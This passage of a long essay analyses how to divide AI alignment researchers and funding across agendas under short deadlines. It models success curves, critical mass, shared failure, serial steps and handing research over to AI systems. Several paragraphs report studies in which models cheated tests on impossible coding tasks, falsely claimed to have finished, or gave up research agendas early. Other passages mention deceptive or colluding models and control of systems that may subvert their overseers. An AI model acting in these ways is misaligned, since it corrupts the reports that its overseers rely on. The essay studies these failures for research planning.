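*s* probably depends on the deadline, because a researcher with six years left can do more work than one with two. Suppose each agenda needs 180 researcher-years to reach 63% of its potential. With six years left, that takes 30 people, so *s* is 30. With 1.8 years left, it takes 100 people, so *s* is 100. The table shows the chance that at least one agenda succeeds.

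| Years left | *s* | All on the favourite | Divided 50/30/20 | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 0.289 | 0.371 | 0.374 (52/36/12) |
| 3 | 60 | 0.243 | 0.257 | 0.269 (66/34/0) |
| 1.8 | 100 | 0.190 | 0.179 | 0.196 (77/23/0) |
| 0.9 | 200 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.118 (100/0/0) |

A near deadline affects how many agendas to pursue in two opposite ways. It removes the chance of a second attempt, which favours running several agendas now. It also reduces the total work the field can do, which favours concentration because the most promising agenda can use a larger share of that work. The first effect can be stronger when money is the only limit, as in the aircraft example, while the second can be stronger when the number of staff is fixed.

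The table supports premise 4, that more effort on the favourite still produces substantial progress. It supports putting most people on the favourite in a wider range of cases than it supports putting everyone there. With 1.8 years left, the best plan still keeps 23 people on the second agenda, but it beats full concentration by only 0.006, and a funder could easily lose more than that by moving people between projects.

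These dates depend on the figure of 180 researcher-years. If each agenda needed four times as much work, putting everyone on the favourite would be best with just under four years left, instead of just under one. So anyone who argues for full concentration because timelines are short needs to say how much work the agendas require, as well as when the deadline falls.

AI agents could reduce the human labour each agenda needs. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* reports that teams at leading AI companies are moving towards agents that write entire software features on their own. If agents halved the human work an agenda needed, a field with three years left would be in the same position as one with six, and dividing it among three agendas would become worthwhile. The people MATS interviewed found that senior engineers used these tools much better than juniors,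 who often accepted bad code. Automation may therefore make it easier to run experiments for several agendas, but each agenda may still lack someone to lead it.

Pursuing several agendas also helps little unless developers can use whichever one succeeds. Scherer and Kitcher both assume that people can recognise a success. The Air Force finds out whether its aircraft flies, but alignment researchers may have no safe and conclusive way to test whether a method works. Suppose the developer can use only one of the three methods and chooses the one with the best reputation. With *s* at 30, dividing the researchers gives a 0.24 chance that the chosen method works, compared with 0.29 if all of them had worked on that method. Researchers who divide their effort need either tests that show which method works or methods that developers can use together.

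### How small a team can be

The curve used so far makes the first researcher on an agenda the most valuable. In practice, one person may achieve very little without colleagues. Kitcher also considers a curve that rises slowly until a method has a critical mass of workers, then climbs quickly and levels off. If *m* is the number of researchers an agenda needs to reach its full potential, it has a fraction

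3(*x*/*m*)² − 2(*x*/*m*)³

of that potential with *x* researchers, up to *m*. An agenda that needs 100 people gets only about 10% of its potential from 20.

Whether the field should pursue both of the two stronger agendas or only the favourite depends on how each agenda's critical mass compares with the size of the field. If each needs 40 people, a field of 100 can fully staff both, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, against 0.30 for the favourite alone. If each needs 100 people, splitting the field evenly lowers that chance to 0.24, so the field should choose the favourite.

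There is some evidence about the size of research groups, but none from alignment. In *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, Kenna and Berche (2010) analysed the ratings from Britain's 2008 assessment of university research. Average quality rose with group size up to a certain point and much more slowly after that. Their explanation is that everyone in a small group can work with everyone else, so each new member adds many possible collaborations, while a large group breaks into smaller ones because nobody can keep up with so many colleagues.

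In applied mathematics, the change came at about 12.5 people. Kenna and Berche define critical mass as half of that upper limit, which makes it about 6 in applied mathematics and about 13 in physics. Under their model, a new post does the most good in a group between critical mass and the upper limit. *Concentration versus dispersion of research resources* (2010) uses the upper limit to explain why the Russell Group of larger British universities and the 1994 Group of smaller ones produced research of similar quality.

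The evidence for critical mass is disputed. *Academic research groups* (2015) notes that several analyses of citations found no sign of it. Good groups also attract more staff, so size may partly be a result of quality. Kenna and Berche accept that this happens but think it is weaker than the effect of size on quality.

If the critical-mass estimates for physics and applied mathematics held for alignment, 100 researchers could form about eight groups of the size needed in physics, or sixteen of the size needed in applied mathematics. That would argue against spreading them across fifty agendas with one or two isolated people on each, but the field could still pursue five at once. A shortage of experienced leaders could be more restrictive. If only four of the 100 researchers could direct an agenda, the field couldn't run eight agendas well, however it assigned the rest.

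The same shortage can also limit the most promising agenda. If its senior researchers already supervise as many juniors as they can, adding twenty more juniors will achieve little, and those juniors may be more useful to a smaller agenda whose leader has time to supervise them.

Some funders are spreading their support much more widely than this. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), announced the first grants from the Alignment Project, the £27 million fund to which OpenAI contributed. Even if all the money went to these 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000, enough for a few researchers for a year or two. The teams needn't be isolated, though, since many recipients may already belong to larger groups and several projects may work on the same agenda.

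### Agendas that fail together

The 0.37 for the divided staff is based on the assumption that the agendas fail independently. *Shared failure* occurs when several agendas fail together because they depend on the same false assumption.

Suppose all three agendas work only if some assumption is true, and it has a 0.5 chance of being true. Keep each agenda's overall chance of success as it was. The chances must then be twice as high if the assumption holds, at 0.487, 0.253 and 0.097, and zero if it doesn't. The chance that at least one succeeds is

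0.5 × [1 − (0.513 × 0.747 × 0.903)] = 0.33.

Putting everyone on the favourite still gives a 0.29 chance of success, so the risk of shared failure has removed about half the benefit of dividing the staff. If the assumption had only a 0.3 chance of being true, and the agendas' overall chances again stayed the same, dividing the staff would give a 0.27 chance, and putting everyone on the favourite would be better.

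Adding agendas can't remove a risk they all share. Five independent agendas with a 0.1 chance each have a 0.41 chance that at least one succeeds. If they all depend on an assumption that has a 0.5 chance of being true, and each still has a 0.1 chance overall, it takes eight agendas to do as well, and the chance of success can't exceed 0.5 however many are added. A funder can often gain more by finding one agenda with a different assumption than by adding several with the same one.

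In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) looked for overlaps of this kind among alignment methods. Their main concern is *defence in depth*, the use of several protections at once so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all ten fail once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same conditions, the combined failure rate is still 10%.

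Dung and Mai compared seven methods by checking which of seven conditions might defeat each one. The table covers five of the methods. Human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and AI feedback replaces or supplements those ratings with an AI system's. Weak-to-strong training uses labels from a less capable supervisor, in the hope that the stronger model will outperform that supervisor. Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns. "Yes" means the condition could defeat the method.

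| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback and weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers refuse to accept extra cost or lower performance | No | No | Unclear | No |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models become deceptive early in training | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | No |
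| Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave widely | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good behaviour in training generalises dangerously | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A funder who supported human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training would gain little diversification, because every condition that could defeat human feedback could also defeat the other two. Debate and representation engineering are a much better pair, since only one condition in the table, dangerous generalisation, could defeat both. Dung and Mai recommend more research on whether developers can combine them.

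The table doesn't show how a funder should divide a budget. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and based it on reasoning and existing research, without new experiments. A "yes" means only that the chance of failure isn't negligible, so an unlikely failure counts as much as a likely one. Two methods might also be vulnerable to the same condition without always failing when it occurs. The overlaps are better evidence of where to look for shared failures than of how often they would happen.

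A company's research agendas can all depend on the same assumptions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, lists five. Two of them are that developers will keep building frontier AI within the current paradigm, and that capabilities won't make large, sudden jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow smoothly. A funder could support three agendas from that strategy and see all three fail if one of these assumptions turned out to be false.

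### Choosing agendas with different assumptions

A method that is weak on its own can be a valuable addition to the most promising one. In the invented example used earlier, current oversight has a 0.60 chance of success if today's evidence carries over and a 0.05 chance if it doesn't. The corresponding chances are 0.45 and 0.15 for explaining models' mechanisms, and 0.20 and 0.25 for new theory. Suppose the funder has already chosen oversight and can afford one more agenda in full.

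| Pair | If today's evidence carries over | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight and mechanisms | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Oversight and new theory | 0.68 | 0.29 |

On its own, new theory beats mechanisms only if the evidence has less than about a 29% chance of carrying over. When paired with oversight, new theory beats mechanisms whenever that chance is below about 49%. This is because mechanisms does best when oversight will probably succeed anyway, which makes much of mechanisms' success redundant. Dung and Mai therefore argue that research should often favour methods with different weaknesses over more reliable methods that fail in the same conditions as existing ones. But at a 70% chance that the evidence carries over, mechanisms is still the better partner for oversight, by 0.60 to 0.56.

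To apply this, a funder needs to know what would have to be true for each agenda to work. Two projects on chain-of-thought monitoring may use different models and detectors, but both fail if a model's written reasoning stops reflecting how it reaches its answers. Interpretability tools that read activations don't require accurate written reasoning, but they require researchers to identify the right patterns inside the model. Agent foundations requires neither, but it requires researchers to find the right concepts. A portfolio of these three would have fewer agendas than one with six kinds of monitoring, but would probably be less exposed to any single wrong assumption.

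It still makes sense to support more than one team working from the same assumption, because a team can fail for ordinary reasons even if its idea is sound. The American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines planned to support two candidates on each of four technologies, with a target of more than 100 million doses by mid-2021 (testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, 2021). The second candidate might succeed if the first had manufacturing trouble, and there were three other technologies in case one didn't work at all. Unlike an alignment funder with a fixed staff, the programme could pay manufacturers to work on all of these candidates at once.

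Real variety is hard to get from a single organisation. Scherer observed that when one organisation runs several approaches in parallel, they tend to follow a "fairly narrow conceptual line" that its professional leaders favour. Opening three new alignment projects under the same research director at a laboratory may therefore add less variety than funding one outside group. The outside group will probably have worse access to the laboratory's best models, so funding one is more useful for agendas that don't need them.

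An unusual agenda must also produce something that developers would adopt. Dung and Mai find relatively few weaknesses in Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain the world and answer questions without pursuing their own goals. But they expect such systems to be substantially less capable than conventional ones for the foreseeable future, so companies in a race would have a strong incentive not to use them. A publicly funded programme might accept the lower capability, but if the deadline were three years away, it would have to both build the system and persuade others to use it by then.

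## Valuing agendas that people cannot finish in time

The calculations for dividing a hundred researchers assumed that sixty people can do in one year what ten people do in six. That is roughly true of writing test cases for a monitor, but not of research in which each step needs the result of the previous one. Several of the most ambitious alignment agendas seem to require this kind of research. If the deadline is near, people may be unable to finish such an agenda no matter how many work on it.

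### Steps that have to come in order

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord called this problem serial depth. Builders can't put up the second storey of a skyscraper before the first, and a risk that calls for a lot of new and deep research may similarly need a long series of results that build on each other. If so, somebody should start early, because adding people later can't make up the lost time. Ord was less certain of this factor than of the others he discussed, since the examples he knew from business took a couple of years at most.

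Ord weighed this against nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing what would help against a distant danger. Someone who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safe may find that a different problem mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. The median expert in a survey at the time expected roughly human-level AI by 2040. Ord therefore recommended putting more effort into choosing a direction, building skills and recruiting over the next decade, and more into specific research after that.

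A near deadline weakens the case for waiting, since researchers can now experiment on systems that resemble the ones they worry about. Serial depth, the number of steps that must be done in order, is a reason to start early only if someone can still complete the steps before the deadline. If an agenda needs six steps of a year each and the deadline is three years away, people needed to start three years ago to finish in time.

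Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for theoretical alignment work, thinks that much alignment research is like this. In his example, the field needs 1,000 person-years of work. Many people can share 900 of them, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If artificial general intelligence is 26 years off, a project that completes all 900 but brings that date forward by two years makes success impossible, because only 24 years remain for the 25-year pieces. Soares was criticising researchers who advance AI capabilities for the sake of a little safety work, but his example also shows a limit to what concentrating researchers on fewer agendas can achieve.

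A hypothetical agenda might need 60 researcher-years of work that people can share, followed by three nine-month steps that a small group must do in order. Twenty people would finish in 5.25 years and sixty in 3.25. Tripling the staff again, to 180, would save only another eight months. If the deadline is two years away, even the entire field could not finish this agenda, because the ordered steps alone take 2.25 years. Premise 4 would then be false even if the agenda were the favourite. But the ordered steps occupy only a few people at a time, so the field can keep them moving without taking many researchers from other work.

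As a rule of thumb, Soares thinks many people can share the work of observing how current models behave, while work that needs a new conceptual framework is mostly sequential. A reader objected that his examples come from mathematics and theory, and that engineers have worked much faster in wartime by working in parallel. The objection is fair for monitoring and for much of interpretability. It is weaker for agent foundations, where researchers are still trying to define the problem.

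### Leaving the rest to AI systems

If people had to finish the work themselves, a three-year deadline would rule out most of agent foundations, because too many of its steps must be done in sequence. Nesov's *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* does not assume that people must finish the work themselves.

1. Before AI progress becomes explosive, there will be AI systems that can help with alignment research or do it themselves.
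2. The people directing those systems can point them at any line of research that somebody has already made clear enough to describe.
3. Work done now adds to these lines of research and clarifies them, even if it is decades from practical use.
4. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI systems' own judgement about what to pursue.
5. So an agenda with no short-term use can still deserve priority, even if AI arrives soon.

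Nesov mainly has agent foundations and decision theory in mind, because interpretability and control may well be useful sooner anyway. He points out that the argument doesn't depend on AI possibly arriving late, as ordinary hedging does. In the lag calculation, a project unfinished at the deadline had no value. If Nesov is right, the relevant lag is the time it takes to get a project to the point where an AI system can continue it, which may be one year instead of twenty.

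AI systems might also get through a long sequence of steps much faster than people. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* suggests that systems about as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people. At 30 times human speed, one of Soares's 25-year pieces would take ten months if it required only thinking. Experiments and human checks wouldn't speed up as much. If the piece had five stages and people took two months to review each, the reviews would double the total to twenty months.

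### Where the tenfold discount could come from

Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter, thought short timelines cut the usefulness of such research by a factor of ten. He gave no derivation for the figure, but one is easy to construct. AI can make an unfinished agenda useful only if capable AI researchers exist for long enough before the deadline, someone devotes computing power to the agenda, the systems do the work properly and people can tell, and starting from the human work gives a better result than starting without it. If each condition has a 56% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 10%. At 80% each it is 41%, and at 30% each it is below 1%. Small disagreements about each condition can therefore determine whether the discount is mild or large enough to rule the research out.

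His main objection is that theorists could be doing more urgent work. How much this matters depends on what a theorist would add to that work, which decreases as more people join it. Even if the value of theory is discounted tenfold, a researcher does more good by working on it when their finished theory would be worth more than ten times what they could add to monitoring. This might be true of a specialist in decision theory but is unlikely for a good software engineer.

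He also suspects motivated reasoning, because people who have worked on theory for years would welcome an argument for continuing. That is a reason to look for evidence on each condition, and some existed by late 2026.

### Whether anyone will spend the computing power

In the top-voted reply to Nesov, Nikola Jurkovic argued that AI agents will pursue an agenda only if a laboratory's leaders choose it, or if the leaders let the agents choose and the agents pick it. If the leaders don't respect an agenda, the agents will probably not work on it, and the human work on it will have been wasted. Jurkovic concluded that the agenda's researchers should concentrate on gaining credibility and on developing a widely accepted account of how their work would help.

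Wentworth disagreed. He wrote that no company stays far ahead for long, so outsiders can direct a nearly leading model at whatever they like as long as some company sells access to one. Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies hold the computing power and would use much more of it for their own research once AI could do research. Thane Ruthenis added that the companies might stop selling their best models, and that if progress accelerated, a 90-day lead could mean a gap as wide as that between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

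Prices so far support Wentworth. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid about $4 an hour to run an AI researcher and $150 an hour for a human one. The evidence on access to AI researchers is less reassuring. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and they report that Anthropic deliberately limited what its Fable 5 model can do in frontier AI research. Such restrictions would hinder an outside group working on agent foundations less than one that needs to train large models, since theory requires little computing power beyond that used to run the AI researcher.

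People also still make the choice inside the companies. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a METR risk assessment that found no evidence that any of four leading developers relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. Jurkovic's advice about credibility therefore seems right for now for work that only those companies can do.

### Whether anyone can trust the result

Another commenter, Haiku, objected that the AI systems people want to hand research to are themselves misaligned. *Training AI to do alignment research* offers the reply that if the agents mostly do their jobs in earnest, as people mostly do, the situation is no worse than if people had done the research.

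Bowkis and colleagues argue that earnest work is not enough. Developers train AI systems to produce work that human judges approve of, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones the judges miss. The systems may also make mistakes that no person would make, and many copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. They consider steering a body of research a fuzzy task that people are bad at supervising.

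An unfinished agenda may also require something impossible, and current models behave worst on impossible tasks. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Cheating on a coding test is fairly easy to catch, but if an AI system claimed to have found the right definition of a goal, the researchers who had been looking for one might not be able to say what was wrong with it.

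For this reason Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, would automate research in a different order. He is optimistic about automating research that people can check through experiments or formal proof, and much less so about conceptual research, which people can check only by thinking and arguing about it. He wants AI systems to do a lot of experimental work first, including work on better ways to check conceptual research. He is also cautiously optimistic that people can build a safe AI researcher at the level of top human experts without major conceptual advances. If he is right, people can leave conceptual research to that AI researcher, but it would have only the time remaining before much more powerful systems arrived.

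Redwood Research thinks the first AI systems to take over such work needn't be perfect, because good enough ones would improve their successors' judgement. It estimates that, given a good start, these systems would have perhaps a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only about a month's lead over other dangers. But the estimate assumes that developers have separately dealt with systems that scheme against them, and Redwood Research considers a rushed handover hugely risky.

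### What AI researchers could do in 2026

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how efficiently models choose experiments. They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, and the same second AI system wrote the code in every run. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end processor. For each task, they took the best attempt by any of 24 human experts and calculated how much less processor time each model needed to reach the same score.

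The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Each attempt ran one experiment at a time, so the measure captures speed through a sequence of steps, and an agenda with serial depth depends on that speed. If the figure carried over to such an agenda, a series of experiments that would take ten months of processor time under an expert's direction would take a little over four months under the model's.

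But these tasks came with a clear score, and most unfinished agendas don't. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the comparison disadvantages Opus because the experts could see their scores. Taken at face value, the result suggests that giving an AI researcher a good measure of progress helps it as much as doubling its computing power for experiments. For many agendas, inventing such a measure may be the most useful thing people can do before a handover.

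None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so this is better evidence about the tasks than about the limits of AI. The tasks also didn't test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving.

### Giving up too soon

Kirgis and colleagues came closer to a real handover. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra money for experiments. One question was about the structure of language models' personas, and the other was how to detect changes in the data given to a certain kind of model.

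The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas resembled the original authors' own. But their papers scored 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections. The first agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The second tried six approaches, rejected all of them within fourteen hours on weak evidence, and never changed course after that, although it had more than a hundred hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had looked for could work. Both agents had an AI reviewer that kept rejecting their drafts, and they responded by adding caveats.

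This is a serious problem for Nesov's argument, because an agenda that people couldn't finish in years is likely to defeat an AI system's first few attempts as well. An agent that behaved like these would try some quick versions of the idea, get poor results and report that the agenda had failed. People might then believe the report and drop a sound line of research. (The agents were at least honest. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and both agents withdrew claims that their experiments didn't support.)

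Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written what they were reading. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the same failures. The models have improved since then. Opus 5.5 is nearly three times as efficient as Opus 4.8 by Jaffe and Sherburn's figures, but greater efficiency on a fixed task doesn't show that a model has learned when to persist and when to start again.

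### Whether a human starting point helps

The condition most specific to Nesov's argument is that AI systems do better if people have done preparatory work. Chen and colleagues tested this almost directly. They had AI systems try to train common faults, such as deception or flattery, out of small language models, and scored each attempt on benchmarks. In 30 runs, the AI systems had to start with an experienced human researcher's idea but could abandon it later. In another 30, they chose their own direction. The two sets of runs did about equally well.

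So where a benchmark quickly exposes bad ideas, one human idea adds little. The result also slightly eases another of Charbel-Raphaël's worries, that handing over a mistaken framework would entrench it, because the human starting points didn't hold the AI researchers back either. Neither conclusion extends safely to agent foundations, where AI systems would have no benchmark for detecting a bad framework. All 60 runs also began with the same survey of published research, so the experiment measured the value of adding one suggestion to years of human work and didn't test Nesov's claim, which is about the value of having a literature to survey.

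An earlier experiment had suggested the opposite. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. According to BestHub's *How 9 Parallel Claude Agents Surpassed Human Researchers in Weak‑to‑Strong Supervision*, nine agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model's full ability, against 23% for human researchers. Agents each given a different vague direction did much better than agents all given the same undirected prompt. The benefit may have come more from variety than from the quality of the directions, but Chen and colleagues found no improvement when they gave five AI researchers different human ideas. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the earlier experiment's gains vanished in production, so even a well-measured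 success may not carry over.

Nesov's fourth step has better support. It says that without human groundwork, people would have to rely on AI systems' judgement about what to pursue. Kanke gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and had them propose and rank small experiments. A separate AI system then tried to run all of the experiments. Of the 415, AI judges rated 194 sound, valuable and new. The models were much worse at choosing among their proposals than at making them. Their top-ranked experiments beat a random pick, but Kanke found no evidence that they beat whichever experiment the model had written down first. About two thirds of the experiments built on the source paper, and only 5% opened a direction that the paper hinted at. If AI systems doing research mostly extend the work people give them, the choice of that work matters a good deal.

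*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement about AI safety research, using 92 pairs of proposals on which experienced researchers had a strong preference. Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice about 77% of the time and the best model 60% of the time. Most models were hard to distinguish from guessing. People's advantage is modest, and agreement among researchers was this high only because Baig and colleagues kept the clearest cases. Before researchers had discussed the proposals with each other, the estimated agreement was 53%.

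The evidence therefore supports handing over some agendas to AI systems more than others. These systems do well on defined problems with a score, where they may need little guidance. On open questions, they propose sensible first steps but then choose badly among them or stop too early, so human groundwork could help more. But nobody has yet shown that it does, and the answers to these questions are also the hardest for people to check.

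### If nothing can work soon

Another argument for long-term research doesn't rely on AI systems to do the research. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* supposes that AI will probably cause a catastrophe soon and that no near-term approach can make this less likely. Near-term work would then be useless, so researchers should choose projects that might succeed over a longer period, even though they will probably never finish them. The post includes recruiting and building up the field among these projects, and says that the conclusion holds whatever the timelines.

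That last claim is true only if near-term work has no chance of success. If it has even a small chance, timelines can change which project is better. Suppose a ten-year project has a 20% chance of solving the problem if people complete it. With a median of five years to the deadline and the same risk every year, they have a 25% chance of completing it in time, so its overall chance of success is 5%, and it beats any near-term project with a lower chance. With a median of two years, its overall chance falls to about 0.6%, and a near-term project with a 1% chance would be better.

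The post does not endorse the pessimistic view and recommends funding a variety of projects. A reader added that nobody could be confident in that view, because people had done too little work on near-term approaches to rule them all out. Developers have tried many more since, and Christiano thinks existing methods will probably keep working until AI is broadly superhuman. Someone who accepts the pessimistic view should also consider work on slowing AI development, because each year gained would raise the chance of finishing the long project.

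### What a handover needs

Mis-Understandings, a commenter on Nesov's post, concluded from it that if AI assistance is near, the most important things for people to produce are a way to verify an approach and information about whether it will ultimately work. Evidence from 2026 suggests some additions to this list.

The written record has to include failures. Published papers mostly describe what worked, so an agent that reads only those will repeat the field's failed attempts and may mistake the first failure for a refutation of the agenda. Researchers can record each failed attempt, why they think it failed, and whether the failure counts against the whole agenda or only that version. They can also say how thorough a test should be before anyone abandons the agenda.

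Somebody must also be able to check the answer without already knowing it. In agent foundations, it is easier to tell whether a theorem has been proved than whether the definitions are right, so people should work on the definitions first and leave the proofs for later. For example, a group looking for a definition of "goal" could compile a hundred cases on which its members agree, including a thermostat, a chess program and a language model playing a character. An AI system could then propose definitions, and the group could reject any that got the cases wrong. Passing wouldn't prove a definition right, but the group would have more to judge it by than how persuasive it sounded. Alongside the cases, the group should write down what result would show that the whole framework is mistaken, to help keep it from becoming entrenched.

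Besides notes, an agenda needs people who understand it well enough to notice when an AI system has quietly replaced the problem with an easier one. Those people also need access to a capable model. If a group writes excellent notes but then dissolves for lack of money, its work will be left to people who can't supervise it. Engineering can wait, and Jurkovic recommends delaying projects that consist mostly of engineering until AI makes it easy. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied could already do it.

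A funder can test much of this before committing years of support. The researchers pick a question whose answer they have found but not yet published. Ten AI runs get the question, the public literature and the group's notes from before they found the answer, and ten more get the same material without the notes. Specialists grade the results without knowing which runs had the notes. At the $3,000 per run that Kirgis and colleagues allowed for model use, the 20 runs would cost $60,000 plus the graders' time, and the trial would take weeks. If the notes made no difference, another year of similar notes would probably add little, unless the graders could identify what was missing from them. The funder would have to repeat the trial as models improved, because a later model might use notes that a current one can't, or might no longer need them.

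## Placing the next researcher or grant

Most decisions are about one job or one grant, made after other people have already made their choices. The agenda with the best chance of success can be a poor place for the next person, because it may already have nearly as many researchers as it can use.

### What one more person adds

The success curve used earlier shows how large this effect can be. With unlimited staff, the favourite would have a 0.30 chance of success and the second agenda 0.20. Each needs 30 people to reach 63% of that chance. Suppose 80 people already work on the favourite and only 10 on the second agenda.

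Adding an 81st person to the favourite agenda raises its chance of success from 27.92% to 27.98%. This matters only if the second agenda fails, which has a 94% chance, so the chance that at least one agenda succeeds rises by 0.06 percentage points. Adding an 11th person to the second agenda raises its chance from 5.67% to 6.14%. This matters only if the favourite fails, which has a 72% chance, so the overall gain is 0.34 percentage points. The next person therefore adds about five times as much to the overall chance of success by joining the second agenda, even though it is less likely to succeed.

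The difference shrinks as people switch. With 90 people, the best division is 53 on the favourite and 37 on the second agenda, so only the first 27 people to switch would help.

It also shrinks as the deadline gets closer, because an agenda then needs more people to do the same work. If reaching 63% of an agenda's potential takes 180 researcher-years, as before, the gains in percentage points are as follows.

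| Years left | People needed for 63% | 81st person on the favourite | 11th person on the second agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 1.8 | 100 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

A short timeline can justify joining a crowded favourite, but in this example the deadline has to be less than about 1.4 years away.

Some people should still join the favourite. With six years left, someone who would be less than a fifth as productive on the second agenda does more good on the first. That could be true of an experienced interpretability researcher considering agent foundations, but it is unlikely for a new graduate who has not yet specialised. The favourite may also be much further ahead than the example assumes, but it would need a potential chance of success of about 0.72, against 0.20 for the second agenda, to be the better choice for the 81st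 person. If both agendas depend on the same assumption, and it has a 50% chance of being true, the second agenda's advantage falls from about five times to a little over three.

A new hire may add less than the table shows. If a team working on the favourite agenda has one vacancy and would otherwise fill it with someone 90% as good, the successful applicant adds only a tenth of the table's gain by taking that job. The runner-up may then do something useful elsewhere, which makes up some of the difference. If a small agenda has no other applicants, the new hire adds the full gain.

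### Where people work now

Applying this method to real agendas requires knowing how many people work on each one. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers about 70 agendas and estimates the full-time staff for most of them. The table gives seven of these estimates, along with the number of papers and posts listed for each agenda.

| Agenda | Estimated full-time staff | Papers and posts listed |
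|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | over 500 | 43 |
| Reverse engineering of networks | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding | 50–100 | 44 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 10–100 | 17 |
| Control | 5–50 | 22 |
| Heuristic explanations | 1–10 | 5 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 6 |

Iterative alignment means improving a model's behaviour by repeatedly adjusting its outputs, and most of the people doing it are on the companies' post-training teams. Sparse coding includes the sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a lower priority. Control is the attempt to get useful work safely from AI systems that may be trying to subvert their overseers. Heuristic explanations is ARC's agenda, which Christiano considers the most promising backup. The learning-theoretic agenda aims for a mathematical theory of agents that covers people and AI systems.

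At least 18 of the 70 agendas have ten people or fewer. Suppose that reverse engineering has 150 people, that heuristic explanations has 5, and that the smaller agenda's potential, meaning its chance of success with unlimited staff, is 10%. If an agenda needs 100 people to reach 63% of its potential, the next person should choose reverse engineering only if its potential is above about 32%. If 30 people are enough, that threshold rises to 93%. Both agendas try to explain how networks work, so they probably share some ways of failing, which would lower both thresholds. But someone who joins the larger agenda because it is "the most promising" is still assuming a much bigger lead than that phrase suggests.

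The counts are rough. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work in all of technical AI safety, hardly more than Arb Research's figure for iterative alignment alone. The two probably differ mainly in whom they count. The first covers teams that work full time on safety research, with 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, while Arb Research includes post-training staff who may spend much of their time making products more useful. Whether iterative alignment is crowded depends on whether those staff count as alignment researchers.

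Even for one team, the headcount depends on who counts as a safety researcher. A reader of the 600-person count thought Google DeepMind had more than 40. When asked in 2024, Google DeepMind said any figure between 30 and 50 was defensible. Another reader noticed that the author's estimates for past years kept rising and inferred that the current total should also be 50 to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 people. The author replied that part of the increase came from a new way of estimating earlier years.

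Totals for each agenda are even less reliable. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives each organisation a single category, so it counts all 40 people at Anthropic as interpretability researchers, although Anthropic also has teams for control, character training and alignment evaluations. Arb Research avoids this by letting people appear under several agendas, but adding its totals together would count some people more than once. Its team spent only about two hours on each entry and relied on public information, which favours work that is easy to publish. A reader from AE Studio found that the original entry on the company's work listed three papers under titles that did not exist. Counting publications doesn't solve the problem either, since iterative alignment and sparse coding have almost the same number in the table despite the difference in staff.

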